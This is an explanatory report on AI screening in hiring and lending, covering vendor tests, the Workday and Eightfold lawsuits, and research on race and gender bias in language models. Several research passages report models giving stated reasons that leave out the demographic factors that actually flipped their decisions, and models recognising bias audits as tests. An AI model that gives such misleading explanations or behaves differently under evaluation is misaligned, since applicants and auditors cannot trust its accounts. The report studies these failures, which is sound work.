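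The models' explanations did not mention hedging as such. Llama 70B's explanations recognized at least a basic grasp of the technical material in 7 of 11 confident interviews but only 2 of 11 hedged ones, though the technical content was the same. An applicant given that feedback might study databases when the problem was saying "I think". A human interviewer might also take hedging as a sign of doubt, and it sometimes is one, although the researchers tried to choose hedges that did not suggest ignorance. They worry that the penalty falls on women, who hedge more, but the interview study they cite found a small difference, with women using 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.3. The experiment covered only software jobs and fairly small models.

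### Talenteria's reply and the limits of the tests

Manatal did not respond to Privacy International. Talenteria accepted that AI scoring of CVs "may involve some variability", but added that qualified recruiters can also disagree about the same CV. The three recruiters who checked Webster's résumés did give different marks, though they all ranked the résumés in the same order.

Talenteria also wrote that the product had changed since the trial. It had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to the GPT-5 family, and it now draws more specific criteria from each job description. Recruiters can also replace the AI's score with their own, which they could not do during the tests, but they still see the AI's score first.

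The company stressed that employers should not hire or reject anyone based solely on its scores. In practice that may be hardest to ensure for rejections, because a recruiter who opens only the "interview" folder never reviews the people in the other one. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, studied automated recruitment and found that the tension between efficiency and meaningful human involvement was most noticeable when employers turned candidates down.

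Privacy International tested two products on free trials, with CVs from two people and ten submissions at a time. The tests were enough to show that identical CVs could get different scores, but too small to estimate how often paying customers' applicants end up on the wrong side of a threshold. Two pairs of CVs are also very little evidence of whether the products generally score AI-written CVs higher. Talenteria said it could not comment conclusively on individual results without the test data and settings, and it gave no figures for how much scores vary in the current version.

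## The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

Privacy International could test Talenteria because the company lets anyone sign up as an employer, but applicants see only their own results. Two American lawsuits will help decide what applicants can do with such limited information. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job seekers argue that the vendor's tools screen out people who are Black, female, disabled or over forty more often than others. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, job seekers argue that the vendor must show applicants what it tells employers about them.

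### A rejection at 1:50 in the morning

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty with anxiety, depression and a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out his allegations. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring platform, and was rejected every time. One job, at Hewlett Packard, had the same requirements as the contract job he already held there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50 a.m.

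Candidate Skills Match is the tool that has drawn the most attention. According to the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), it extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and gives the employer a label such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which rates how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday acquired both features when it bought HiredScore in 2024. Mobley alleged that pymetrics assessments also fed into the screening, through a feature that Workday describes as a bridge to other companies' products.

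Workday calls the claims false. The company says that its technology considers only job qualifications, that its tools make no hiring decisions, and that it tests them rigorously, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

### From the first complaint to the 2027 hearing

Mobley sued in February 2023, and the court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024. The laws he relied on cover employers, their agents and employment agencies. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the complaint had not shown that Workday was any of these.

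In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let a revised complaint proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants to its software. By contrast, she reasoned, a spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used it to sort applicants by birthdate and reject everyone over forty, because the program takes no part in choosing. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because being aware of unequal effects does not amount to intending them. A learned model can produce unequal effects that nobody intended or even noticed, so disparate impact, which requires no intent, is the more natural claim in such cases.

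In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which people must choose to join. In March 2026 she held that federal age law lets job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held the opposite, so the age claim could still fail on appeal. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a timeline of the case, shows that in July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early.

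Her ruling of June 22, 2026 widened the case. She held that California's discrimination law can protect applicants outside California because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters there, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also kept a claim that the tools detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, in an applicant's history. She dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

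By September the plaintiffs had asked for class status, which would cover whole groups of applicants without each person having to join. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Lin will hear the motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate.

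### Proof from results

To establish a disparate-impact claim, plaintiffs must show a significant disparity between groups, identify the practice they are challenging, and show that the practice causes the disparity. They don't need to know how the software computes a score, because they can name "the use of this tool" as the practice and compare outcomes across groups. Title VII also lets plaintiffs challenge a decision process as a whole if its elements cannot be separated for analysis.

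At the start of a case, the allegations need only be plausible. In the 2024 order, Lin likened Mobley's record to that of a hundred qualified people like him all failing at one employer. That comparison favors Mobley, because his hundred applications share one work history, and whatever puts off one employer may put off the next. Some applicants would also fail every time by chance. If only 3% of applications got past the first screen, about one in twenty people who sent a hundred would never get through (0.97 to the hundredth power is 0.048). The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software made the decision, but a rule set by the employer, such as a required license, could have triggered it. These facts were enough to open the case to discovery, when each side can demand evidence, but would not be enough to win it.

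To win, the plaintiffs need records of who applied, how the tool labeled them and what happened next. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday produce two sources of this evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege covers Workday's bias-testing data because its lawyers selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The applicant records belong to Workday's customers under its contracts, and Beeler found that Workday did not legally control them. The plaintiffs have subpoenaed some customers, and some of those replied that Workday should supply the data. A court order could remove this kind of opacity by requiring disclosure.

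In its November filings, Workday says that nothing shows its AI ever scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. Lin had expected the parties to estimate age from graduation years or work histories when they identified people to notify.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. The comparison is reasonable, but it is a weak test. If a feature halved a person's chance of an interview from 2% to 1%, that person could expect about one interview from 112 applications instead of two. Comparing the labels that people over and under forty received for the same jobs would reveal far more.

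Workday argues that hundreds of employers used different features in different ways, so they can't be judged together. In the 2025 order, Lin reasoned that a single policy can have a provable overall effect even if some units show no effect. But an overall figure can also hide harm in individual positions, as it did for pymetrics. Plaintiffs who rely on one nationwide ratio could lose even if many jobs would have failed the test individually.

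### What the score measures

If the plaintiffs prove a disparity, the question shifts from the tool's effects to what it measures, and the defense can try to justify the tool. Under Title VII, the defense must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The age discrimination law sets a lower standard, requiring only that the practice rest on a reasonable factor other than age.

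Despite its name, a "skills match" label could measure things unrelated to the job. Suppose that older applicants write "bookkeeping" where the posting says "financial operations", and that the model treats the two terms as only loosely related. The label would then partly measure how recent an applicant's vocabulary is. A study showing that people labeled "strong" perform well on average would not rule this out, but a paired-input test that swapped the two terms could.

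The defense bears the burden of proof at this stage, so opacity can hurt the company as well as the applicants. Workday may want to cite its bias tests, but courts generally don't let a party rely on privileged results while withholding the data behind them. If the defense meets its burden, the burden shifts back to the plaintiffs, who can still win under Title VII by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve it as well. Plaintiffs will find it hard to propose a better version of the model if they can't examine the current one.

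The EEOC supported Mobley in 2024, but the federal government has since turned against this kind of claim. In April 2025 the president ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority, and the Justice Department went further in its June 2026 opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. Neither the order nor the opinion repeals the statutes or binds Judge Lin. Private plaintiffs can sue without the EEOC's support, but they have to gather the evidence themselves, which makes the May ruling a bigger setback for them.

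### Audits and the vendors' own figures

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some of this evidence before anyone sues. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios within the year before use, publish a summary, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The law does not set a passing score. It requires ratios for sex, race and ethnicity but not for age or disability, so the required audit would not have tested Mobley's age and disability claims.

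Under the city's rules, the law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgment or outweighs every other factor. An employer that says its recruiters make the decisions, as Workday says of its customers, may conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Enforcement has been weak. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one violation, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

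State rules reach further in some respects. California regulations in force since October 2025 make anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and the state requires employers to give notice that they use AI. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since October bars employers from citing their use of AI as a defense to discrimination claims.

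Workday publishes an "AI Fact Sheet" that mentions its bias testing. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by doing so, but Beeler disagreed. Workday can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias without showing the plaintiffs the results.

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), by Eitan Anzenberg and three colleagues at Eightfold, compared the company's Match Score with general-purpose language models on about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957 for Match Score and 0.809 for the best of the language models. The researchers were assessing their employer's product on the company's own data, and they pooled the jobs, but an outsider with the data could check the figures.

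### A score as a consumer report

Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold in a California court on January 20, 2026, and the case had moved to federal court by late April. Their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* alleges that the company secretly collects sensitive and often inaccurate information about applicants and scores them from 0 to 5. These claims do not require them to prove bias. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists social media profiles, location data and online activity among the alleged sources, and "team player" and "introvert" among the alleged labels. Eightfold told reporters that it uses data shared by candidates or provided by customers and does not scrape social media.

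The Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply reports to others, including reports used for hiring. If Eightfold is such a company and its score is such a report, the Act's requirements apply. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* explains that an employer must tell applicants in a separate document that it will obtain a report, get their written permission, and give them a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it. Applicants can then dispute errors.

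The source of the data could therefore matter a great deal. A company that gathers outside information about people looks much like a credit bureau, while one that only processes what an applicant sent to an employer can argue that it just provides the employer's software.

A win for the applicants would help most with factual errors. An applicant could spot a job with the wrong dates, or a four-year gap that a text-extraction error created, and have it corrected. Applicants might still not see their match scores, because the Act does not require a reporting agency to disclose "risk scores or predictors" when people ask for their file, and a court might put match scores in that category. They may have a better chance of getting the score through the employer's duty to give them the report before rejecting them.

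Neither route would tell applicants how the model used the facts. Mobley's résumé correctly states that he graduated from Morehouse in 1995. A report containing that line would give him nothing to dispute, even if the model had marked him down for the college or the year. The Act mainly protects the accuracy of the record, whereas European data protection law can entitle people to an explanation of an automated decision. Pomerleau's trouble with his own small network suggests that publishing the model's weights would not help an applicant much either. Correcting an error might help a little if the vendor scored the file again and disclosed both scores, because the applicant would then have a paired-input test of that fact.

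## Race and gender inside language models that screen résumés

Workday can keep its bias-testing data from the plaintiffs, but anyone with access to a language model can submit the same résumé under two names and compare the answers. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran this test on eight models and found gaps that simpler tests had missed. Four of the models had published weights, so they could also change those models' activations and see whether the decisions changed.

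### Fair until the prompt named an employer

The test used 111 real résumés from people in information technology. Names and pronouns identified each applicant as Black or White and as a man or a woman, and the model output yes or no on whether the employer should interview the applicant.

Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias. One was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another told the model not to discriminate for or against historically disadvantaged groups and mentioned legal consequences. A third asked it to check for hidden assumptions and to consider whether a missing requirement was necessary. The fourth and longest described principles of fair hiring and warned that a model might favor one group "even with good intentions".

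The models looked fair when the prompt contained little else. Karvonen and Marks then added the company's name, the job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows results for the four models with published weights when the company was Meta, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means Black applicants got more interviews.

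| Model | Interview rate, simple prompt | Race gap | Interview rate, Meta prompt | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 1.9 | 40% | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | −0.7 | 54% | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 0.5 | 83% | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 0.5 | 80% | 2.1 |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had average racial gaps of about 7 to 9 points with the Meta prompt. The gap could be larger under individual instructions. When told to check for hidden assumptions, Mistral chose 50.9% of Black applicants and 36.0% of White ones. Gender gaps were generally smaller and favored women.

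The direction was the same with text from General Motors and Palantir. The researchers deleted the part of Meta's page about bringing together people from varied backgrounds, which might have explained the result, but the gaps stayed about as large. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which used an automated search for hidden influences, also found a preference for women in five of seven models on the same résumés.

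The models' stated reasons did not reveal the influence of race or gender. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never acknowledged either. It accepted one résumé under the name Tamika Williams because experience in government IT was transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because the experience was mostly in government and the military.

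### Did the context create the bias or expose it?

Karvonen and Marks describe the effect of context as unpredictable, but selectivity may partly explain it. In their figures, the gaps were largest where the added text had made a model most selective. A model that accepts 95% of applicants has few borderline cases, so a small preference for one group changes hardly any decisions. The same preference changes many more when the model accepts only half.

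Gemini's results fit this well. With the Meta prompt and only a yes or no answer, it accepted 49% of applicants and the race gap was 8.4 points. When it had to write a sentence or two of reasoning first, it accepted 87% and the gap almost disappeared. When it was then told to accept only applicants in about the top 10%, it accepted 47% and the gap rose to 7.4 points.

Selectivity can't be the whole explanation, though. Under the instruction that mentioned legal consequences, GPT-4o accepted 69% of applicants with the simple prompt and 61% with the Meta prompt, but the race gap grew from 0.5 to 7.1 points. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing the probability of "yes" for the two versions of each résumé, which would show a preference even when the model accepted both.

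An employer can't rely on a fairness test that used a different prompt. It should test with the job text and selectivity it will use in hiring, and test again when either changes.

### A college instead of a name

Removing names from résumés doesn't necessarily remove information about race. In a further test, Karvonen and Marks took anonymized résumés and added one line saying the applicant was an active member of a college's alumni tech network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. They chose colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities.

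All four open models favored the applicants from Howard and Morehouse. The average gap was 7.6 points for both Mistral and Gemma-3 12B, and between 2 and 3 points for the other two. Mobley, whose résumé lists Morehouse, alleges the opposite effect, but these tests don't show how Workday's tools behave.

A college can suggest things other than race, such as prestige or the subjects it is known for. The researchers acknowledge this and say their best evidence that race is involved comes from what happened when they changed the model's activations.

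### Moving each activation to the midpoint

At each layer of a language model, the activations for a token form a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The average point for inputs about Black people may differ slightly from the average point for inputs about White people. The line from one average to the other gives a direction for race, and an activation's position along that line is its projection. The repair, called affine concept editing, gives every activation the same projection.

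Karvonen and Marks found the directions using invented decision scenarios that a language model had written for an earlier study. They did not use the résumés, so the repair had to work on text quite unlike the scenarios it was derived from. The procedure had four steps.

First, they averaged the activations for the two groups, which gives two points, m₁ and m₂.

Second, they subtracted one average from the other and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, s, so that coordinates with naturally large values would not dominate. (A tiny constant added to s prevents division by zero.) They then scaled the result to length 1:

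d = (m₁ − m₂) / s

u = d / |d|

Third, they calculated where each average lies along u and took the midpoint:

b = ½ (m₁·u + m₂·u)

The dot stands for multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products.

Finally, while the model processed a résumé, they moved each activation v along u until its projection equaled b:

v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

They did this for race and for gender, at every token and in every layer.

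In an invented two-dimensional example, the average is (9, 8) for Black applicants and (1, 2) for White applicants, and both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the averages is (8, 6). Dividing it by its length, 10, gives u = (0.8, 0.6). The averages project onto u at 12 and 2, and the midpoint is 7.

A résumé might produce the activation (10, 5) under a Black-sounding name and (6, 2) under a White-sounding one. The projections are 11 and 6. The repair moves the first activation back by 4 and the second forward by 1, so both end up at (6.8, 2.6) and the rest of the model receives the same activation for either name.

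If the second activation had been (6, 3), the repair would have moved it to (6.32, 3.24), and the two activations would still differ. The repair removes differences along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. This preserves other information, such as years of experience, but also any trace of race that doesn't lie along u.

A simpler method sets the projection to zero. In the example, zero does not fall between the two groups' averages, so the later layers would receive values unlike those they normally process. In early trials, zeroing worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

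### Equal interview rates, at a cost

With the Meta prompt, the repair reduced the average race gap to 0.6 points or less in all four models. It also worked on the college test, although Gemma-3 12B then favored the predominantly White colleges by about 2 points. Since the directions came from other texts that marked race in other ways, this result supports the view that the model had inferred race from the college.

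Some individual gaps are larger than the averages. The repaired Gemma-3 12B still favored women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another, and these gaps partly cancel out in the average.

The repair also changed how many applicants got interviews. Mistral had selected 34% of White applicants and 46% of Black applicants. After the repair it selected 33% of each, closing the gap by lowering the rate for Black applicants. Gemma-3 12B's rates rose from 48% for White applicants and 59% for Black applicants to 67% for both. An employer using the repaired Gemma model would have to conduct far more interviews, or set a stricter threshold and test the model again.

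The researchers measured the loss of general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma-2, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. The exam does not measure how well a model judges applicants, so it is unclear whether the repair made the models' choices better or worse.

The repair shows that the models' internal representation of race and gender, or of something closely tied to them, influenced the decisions. A paired-input test alone can't show this, because a name might matter for another reason, such as how common it is. The repair does not explain why the company text strengthened this influence. In an exploratory analysis with sparse autoencoders, race and gender features seemed more prominent in the models that later showed larger gaps, but there were too few models to draw a conclusion.

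Most employers can't use the method either, because they don't have the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks themselves could not apply it to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini.

Examining a model's activations can also reveal differences that its outputs don't show. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction for expertise in the activations of three small models by comparing sentences such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" with sentences an expert might write. Pushing Llama-3-8B away from expertise on a version of the same hiring task cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. In a separate question-answering task, stating a user's race or gender moved activations along this direction, while the reading level of the answers hardly changed. However, the evidence on race and gender is weak, because one caption describes those differences as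 not significant.

### Older and newer models

Bias has not always run in the direction that Karvonen and Marks found in models from 2024 and 2025. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models about 24,000 pairs of invented applicants for real job postings, with the two applicants in each pair differing only in name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.1 percentage points more often and men 1.9 points more often. None of the 13 later models favored White applicants to a statistically significant degree. Most favored Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, and most of those tested on gender favored women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

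That study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation. But a change in how companies train models could explain the reversal. Models first learn to predict text, and then developers use selected examples and human preferences to shape their answers, a stage called post-training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after this stage. Post-training increased the advantage of women and of Black applicants about fivefold. Across all the post-trained models in the study, women were 13% more likely to be selected than otherwise identical men, Black applicants were 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled applicants were 6% less likely than others.

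The fivefold increase is less alarming than it sounds, because before post-training the models chose nearly at random, which left little room for bias. The weight they gave to qualifications also started near zero and rose to between three and five times its earlier level. Still, post-training could have taught the models to use qualifications without also teaching them to use race.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) also compared models before and after post-training, having ten open models choose between two applicants. It found that post-training made the models 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45, with eight of the ten shifting in this direction. Karvonen and Marks did not test age or disability, so a model that passed their test could still disadvantage older or disabled applicants.

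### Small gaps and noisy scores

Audits of the newest models have found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side, so Vohra and Ravikiran asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference by race after correction for multiple testing. The first-listed candidate gained about a tenth of a rank, an effect at least as large as that of any demographic detail.

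When the candidates in a ranking differed only in their names, the models always ranked them as tied. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. They also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties may have resulted from the identical text rather than the apparent purpose of the request. Either way, this kind of test can't reveal a preference, so the researchers relied on rankings in which the comparison was hidden among candidates of varying quality.

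These results contradict Karvonen and Marks less directly than they seem to. The prompts were minimal and left out the company text that had brought out the earlier gaps. The models shortlisted 56% of the hiring applications, which left plenty of room for a gap. But those applications were based on only 12 profiles, and if each model clearly accepted some and clearly rejected others, few would have been borderline enough for a name to change the decision.

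Random variation can also hide a gap between groups. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, had GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol score 572 résumés and found no significant effect of race, gender or origin on scores or ranks. When the models scored the unchanged résumés seven times, an average of 18% of the top five candidates dropped out of GPT-6.1 Sol's shortlist per run, and 30% out of GPT-6 Luna's. Adding a demographic detail to the résumé displaced about as many candidates, or fewer.

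The same researchers tested JEV, a small model that returns probabilities for fixed options instead of writing text. Its scores barely change between runs, so the researchers could detect significant demographic effects as small as 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. The largest effect was 0.37 points. For GPT-6.1 Sol, they estimated an advantage of 0.30 points for résumés that stated the applicant was Black, but this was not significant because the model's scores vary more between runs. A model can therefore show no significant bias even if its estimated gap is larger than that of a model that does. For an applicant near the cut-off, the variation between runs is a bigger problem than either gap.

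### Interviews for women, higher salaries for men

Results also depend on what researchers ask the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate a salary for each of 2,484 résumés, in versions for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. Each model did this in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The senior role did not consistently narrow the gap.

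Those figures combine the effect of gender with the effect of different wording. The female versions contained words such as "empathetic" and the male versions words such as "decisive", and the leadership roles also differed. To separate the two effects, the researchers swapped the names and the descriptions independently in a smaller experiment with 300 résumés and four models. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in every case. In the ordinary recruiter's role, a male name, title and pronouns alone raised it by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models, but in the senior role they raised it in only one.

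The results for GPT-4o-mini show why the wording matters. Its estimates were $899 higher for the male versions in the ordinary role, but the smaller experiment found no significant effect from the name, title and pronouns alone. In Gao and colleagues' study, where applicants differed only in name, the same model favored women for callbacks.

The findings on DeepSeek are harder to reconcile. Gao and colleagues found that it favored women for callbacks, while Keita and colleagues found that it estimated higher salaries when given a male name and pronouns, even when the descriptions were otherwise the same. The two studies may have used different versions of the model. But both results could be right, because a salary estimate partly predicts pay in a labor market where men earn more, while developers have probably trained models to make callback decisions fairly. Keita and colleagues did not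 test this explanation. If it is correct, an employer who checks only callbacks could miss a gender gap in the same model's salary estimates.

The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study set in Japan, describes earlier work in which ChatGPT's assessments of candidates reproduced the gendered language of the advertisements.

### Estimating weights without opening the model

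Most of these tests change one detail and measure the effect. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) changed many details independently and estimated the effect of each. They work for Malt, a European marketplace for freelancers, and tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Malt was using.

They built 10,800 profiles of software developers and 16 project descriptions, and the model scored all 172,800 combinations from 0 to 10. In real data, experienced freelancers also tend to have better reputations and higher rates, which makes it hard to say what a score responds to. Here every level of experience appeared equally often with every reputation, rate and type of name, so those links were absent. The researchers then fitted a weighted sum:

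score = score of a reference profile + the sum of the weights for each difference from it

The reference profile had a European man's name, a master's degree and a perfect match to the project. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, having no reputation on the platform by 1.2, clearly different skills by 0.7, and a bachelor's degree instead of a master's by 0.06. A woman's name raised it by 0.002 points and an Arabic man's name by 0.001, neither significant. The weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, so it describes this model's behavior on these profiles well, though the model may calculate its scores differently.

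Effects in opposite directions can produce an average near zero. When everything else matched the project, an Arabic name lowered the score by 0.026 points. But the penalty for too little experience was 0.071 points smaller for applicants with Arabic names, so an inexperienced man with an Arabic name scored 0.045 points higher than an equally inexperienced man with a European one. These differences are tiny next to the 2.25 points for experience and would matter only in a near tie. Names had more influence when the researchers asked the model to rank candidates side by side, but Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this with newer models.

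This method doesn't need access to weights or activations, so a vendor or a large employer could run it on the product they use. But Hoffmann and colleagues left out women with Arabic names because there were so few among the platform's developers, so their results can't show how the model would treat them.

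## Reasons that models leave out when they decide on jobs, loans and admissions

Claude Sonnet 4 reviewed two loan applications from an invented applicant, Miguel Garcia, that were identical except for one sentence about his religion. It approved one and rejected the other. In both cases, it wrote out its reasoning and discussed the same debt-to-income ratio. It treated the ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by Garcia's creditworthiness in the approval. It did not give religion as a reason in either case.

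The example comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot*, the automated search for hidden influences that also found a preference for women on résumés. The example proves little by itself, because the model answered each version only once. But across 2,500 pairs of applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. It gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

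The researchers call such a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. Changing the factor must shift decisions in one direction more than chance would explain, and the model must cite the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. Dismissing a factor counts as citing it, as when a model writes that religion is "not a factor", but merely repeating a fact from the application does not.

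### How the search works

Karvonen and Marks decided in advance to test race and gender. The search in *Biases in the Blind Spot* instead uses a language model to choose what to vary.

The program first sorts the applications into ten clusters by similarity and takes three from each. It gives these 30 applications to OpenAI's o3, which proposes factors that might sway a biased person. The program doesn't give o3 any decisions, so o3 can't simply pick factors that happened to correlate with approval.

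For each factor, a second model writes two versions of every application, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model rates up to 100 of these pairs, and the program drops the factor unless at least three quarters of the pairs differ in little besides that factor. This removed 42% of the candidate factors. The program dropped résumé length because the shorter résumés also listed fewer achievements. One test of age, which is at issue in the Workday lawsuit, failed because the versions for older applicants also showed longer careers.

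The program next checks whether the model under test mentions each factor when it decides on the original applications. If the model gives a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, the program drops that factor as not hidden. It then tests the remaining factors on the paired versions and applies the same limit to the pairs whose decisions flipped.

### Counting the flips

The program uses McNemar's test to decide whether a factor had an effect. The test considers only pairs in which the two versions get different decisions. For example, a model might decide on 2,500 pairs of loan applications, with one version naming a minority religion and the other the majority religion. If it gives both versions the same answer in 2,272 pairs, approves only the minority version in 160, and approves only the majority version in 68, the net effect is 160 minus 68, divided by 2,500, or 3.7 percentage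 points in favor of the minority religion.

If religion had no influence, random sampling would still flip some decisions, but about equally often in each direction. The 228 flips would split roughly 114 to 114. The test measures how far the real split is from that:

(160 − 68)² / (160 + 68) = 8,464 / 228 ≈ 37

In a single test, a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value of 37 or higher about once in a billion tests.

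Claude's real result had the same net effect but was less clear-cut. The reported p-value was about one in a million, which corresponds to a test statistic of about 24. That implies roughly 350 flips, perhaps 220 in one direction and 130 in the other. Most of them cancel out, and many were probably random.

Because the search tests many factors, the researchers used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of factors tested. For Claude's loan decisions, 84 factors passed the first check for mention, so each needed a p-value of at most 0.05 / 84, or about 0.0006, which takes a test statistic of about 12. This correction is stricter than the one in the pymetrics study and keeps the chance of any false alarm in a run to about 5%.

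To save money, the program starts with about 200 applications and adds more in stages. It stops testing a factor early if the evidence is overwhelming. The threshold for this is very high at first, because checking the results repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. The program also drops a factor whose chance of reaching significance has fallen below 1%. Early stopping cut the cost by about a third. The whole study cost about $5,000, or $97 for each hidden influence it found.

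### What the models left out

The researchers tested seven models from 2025 on the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's experiment, 2,500 invented loan applications, and 1,500 invented university applications. They found 52 hidden influences, which moved approval rates by 3.4 percentage points on average. Some of the 52 are different ways of testing the same thing, such as changing a first name or only the pronouns.

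| Task | Applicants favored | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 of 7 | 2.8 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 of 7 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 of 7 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People with fluent English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
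| Loans | People who write formally | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 of 7 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 of 7 | 2.6 to 5.8 |

The language and style effects are new findings that an audit of race and gender would have missed. Listing Spanish on a résumé raised QwQ-32B's interview rate for a job whose description didn't ask for any language. In a follow-up, the researchers added French, German, Mandarin or Spanish to résumés. Spanish had the largest effect in three of four models, while French and German had almost no effect, so the researchers suspect that the models respond partly to ethnicity. The evidence for this is weak because the follow-up used only 200 pairs per language, none of its effects remained significant after correction, and QwQ-32B was not among the four models.

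In the flipped pairs, the models often judged the same fact differently. In one application, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude found this "exceptionally high for a janitor" and raised the possibility of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but called it a strong income when the application described him as African American. Each explanation sounds reasonable on its own, and a loan officer would normally see only one.

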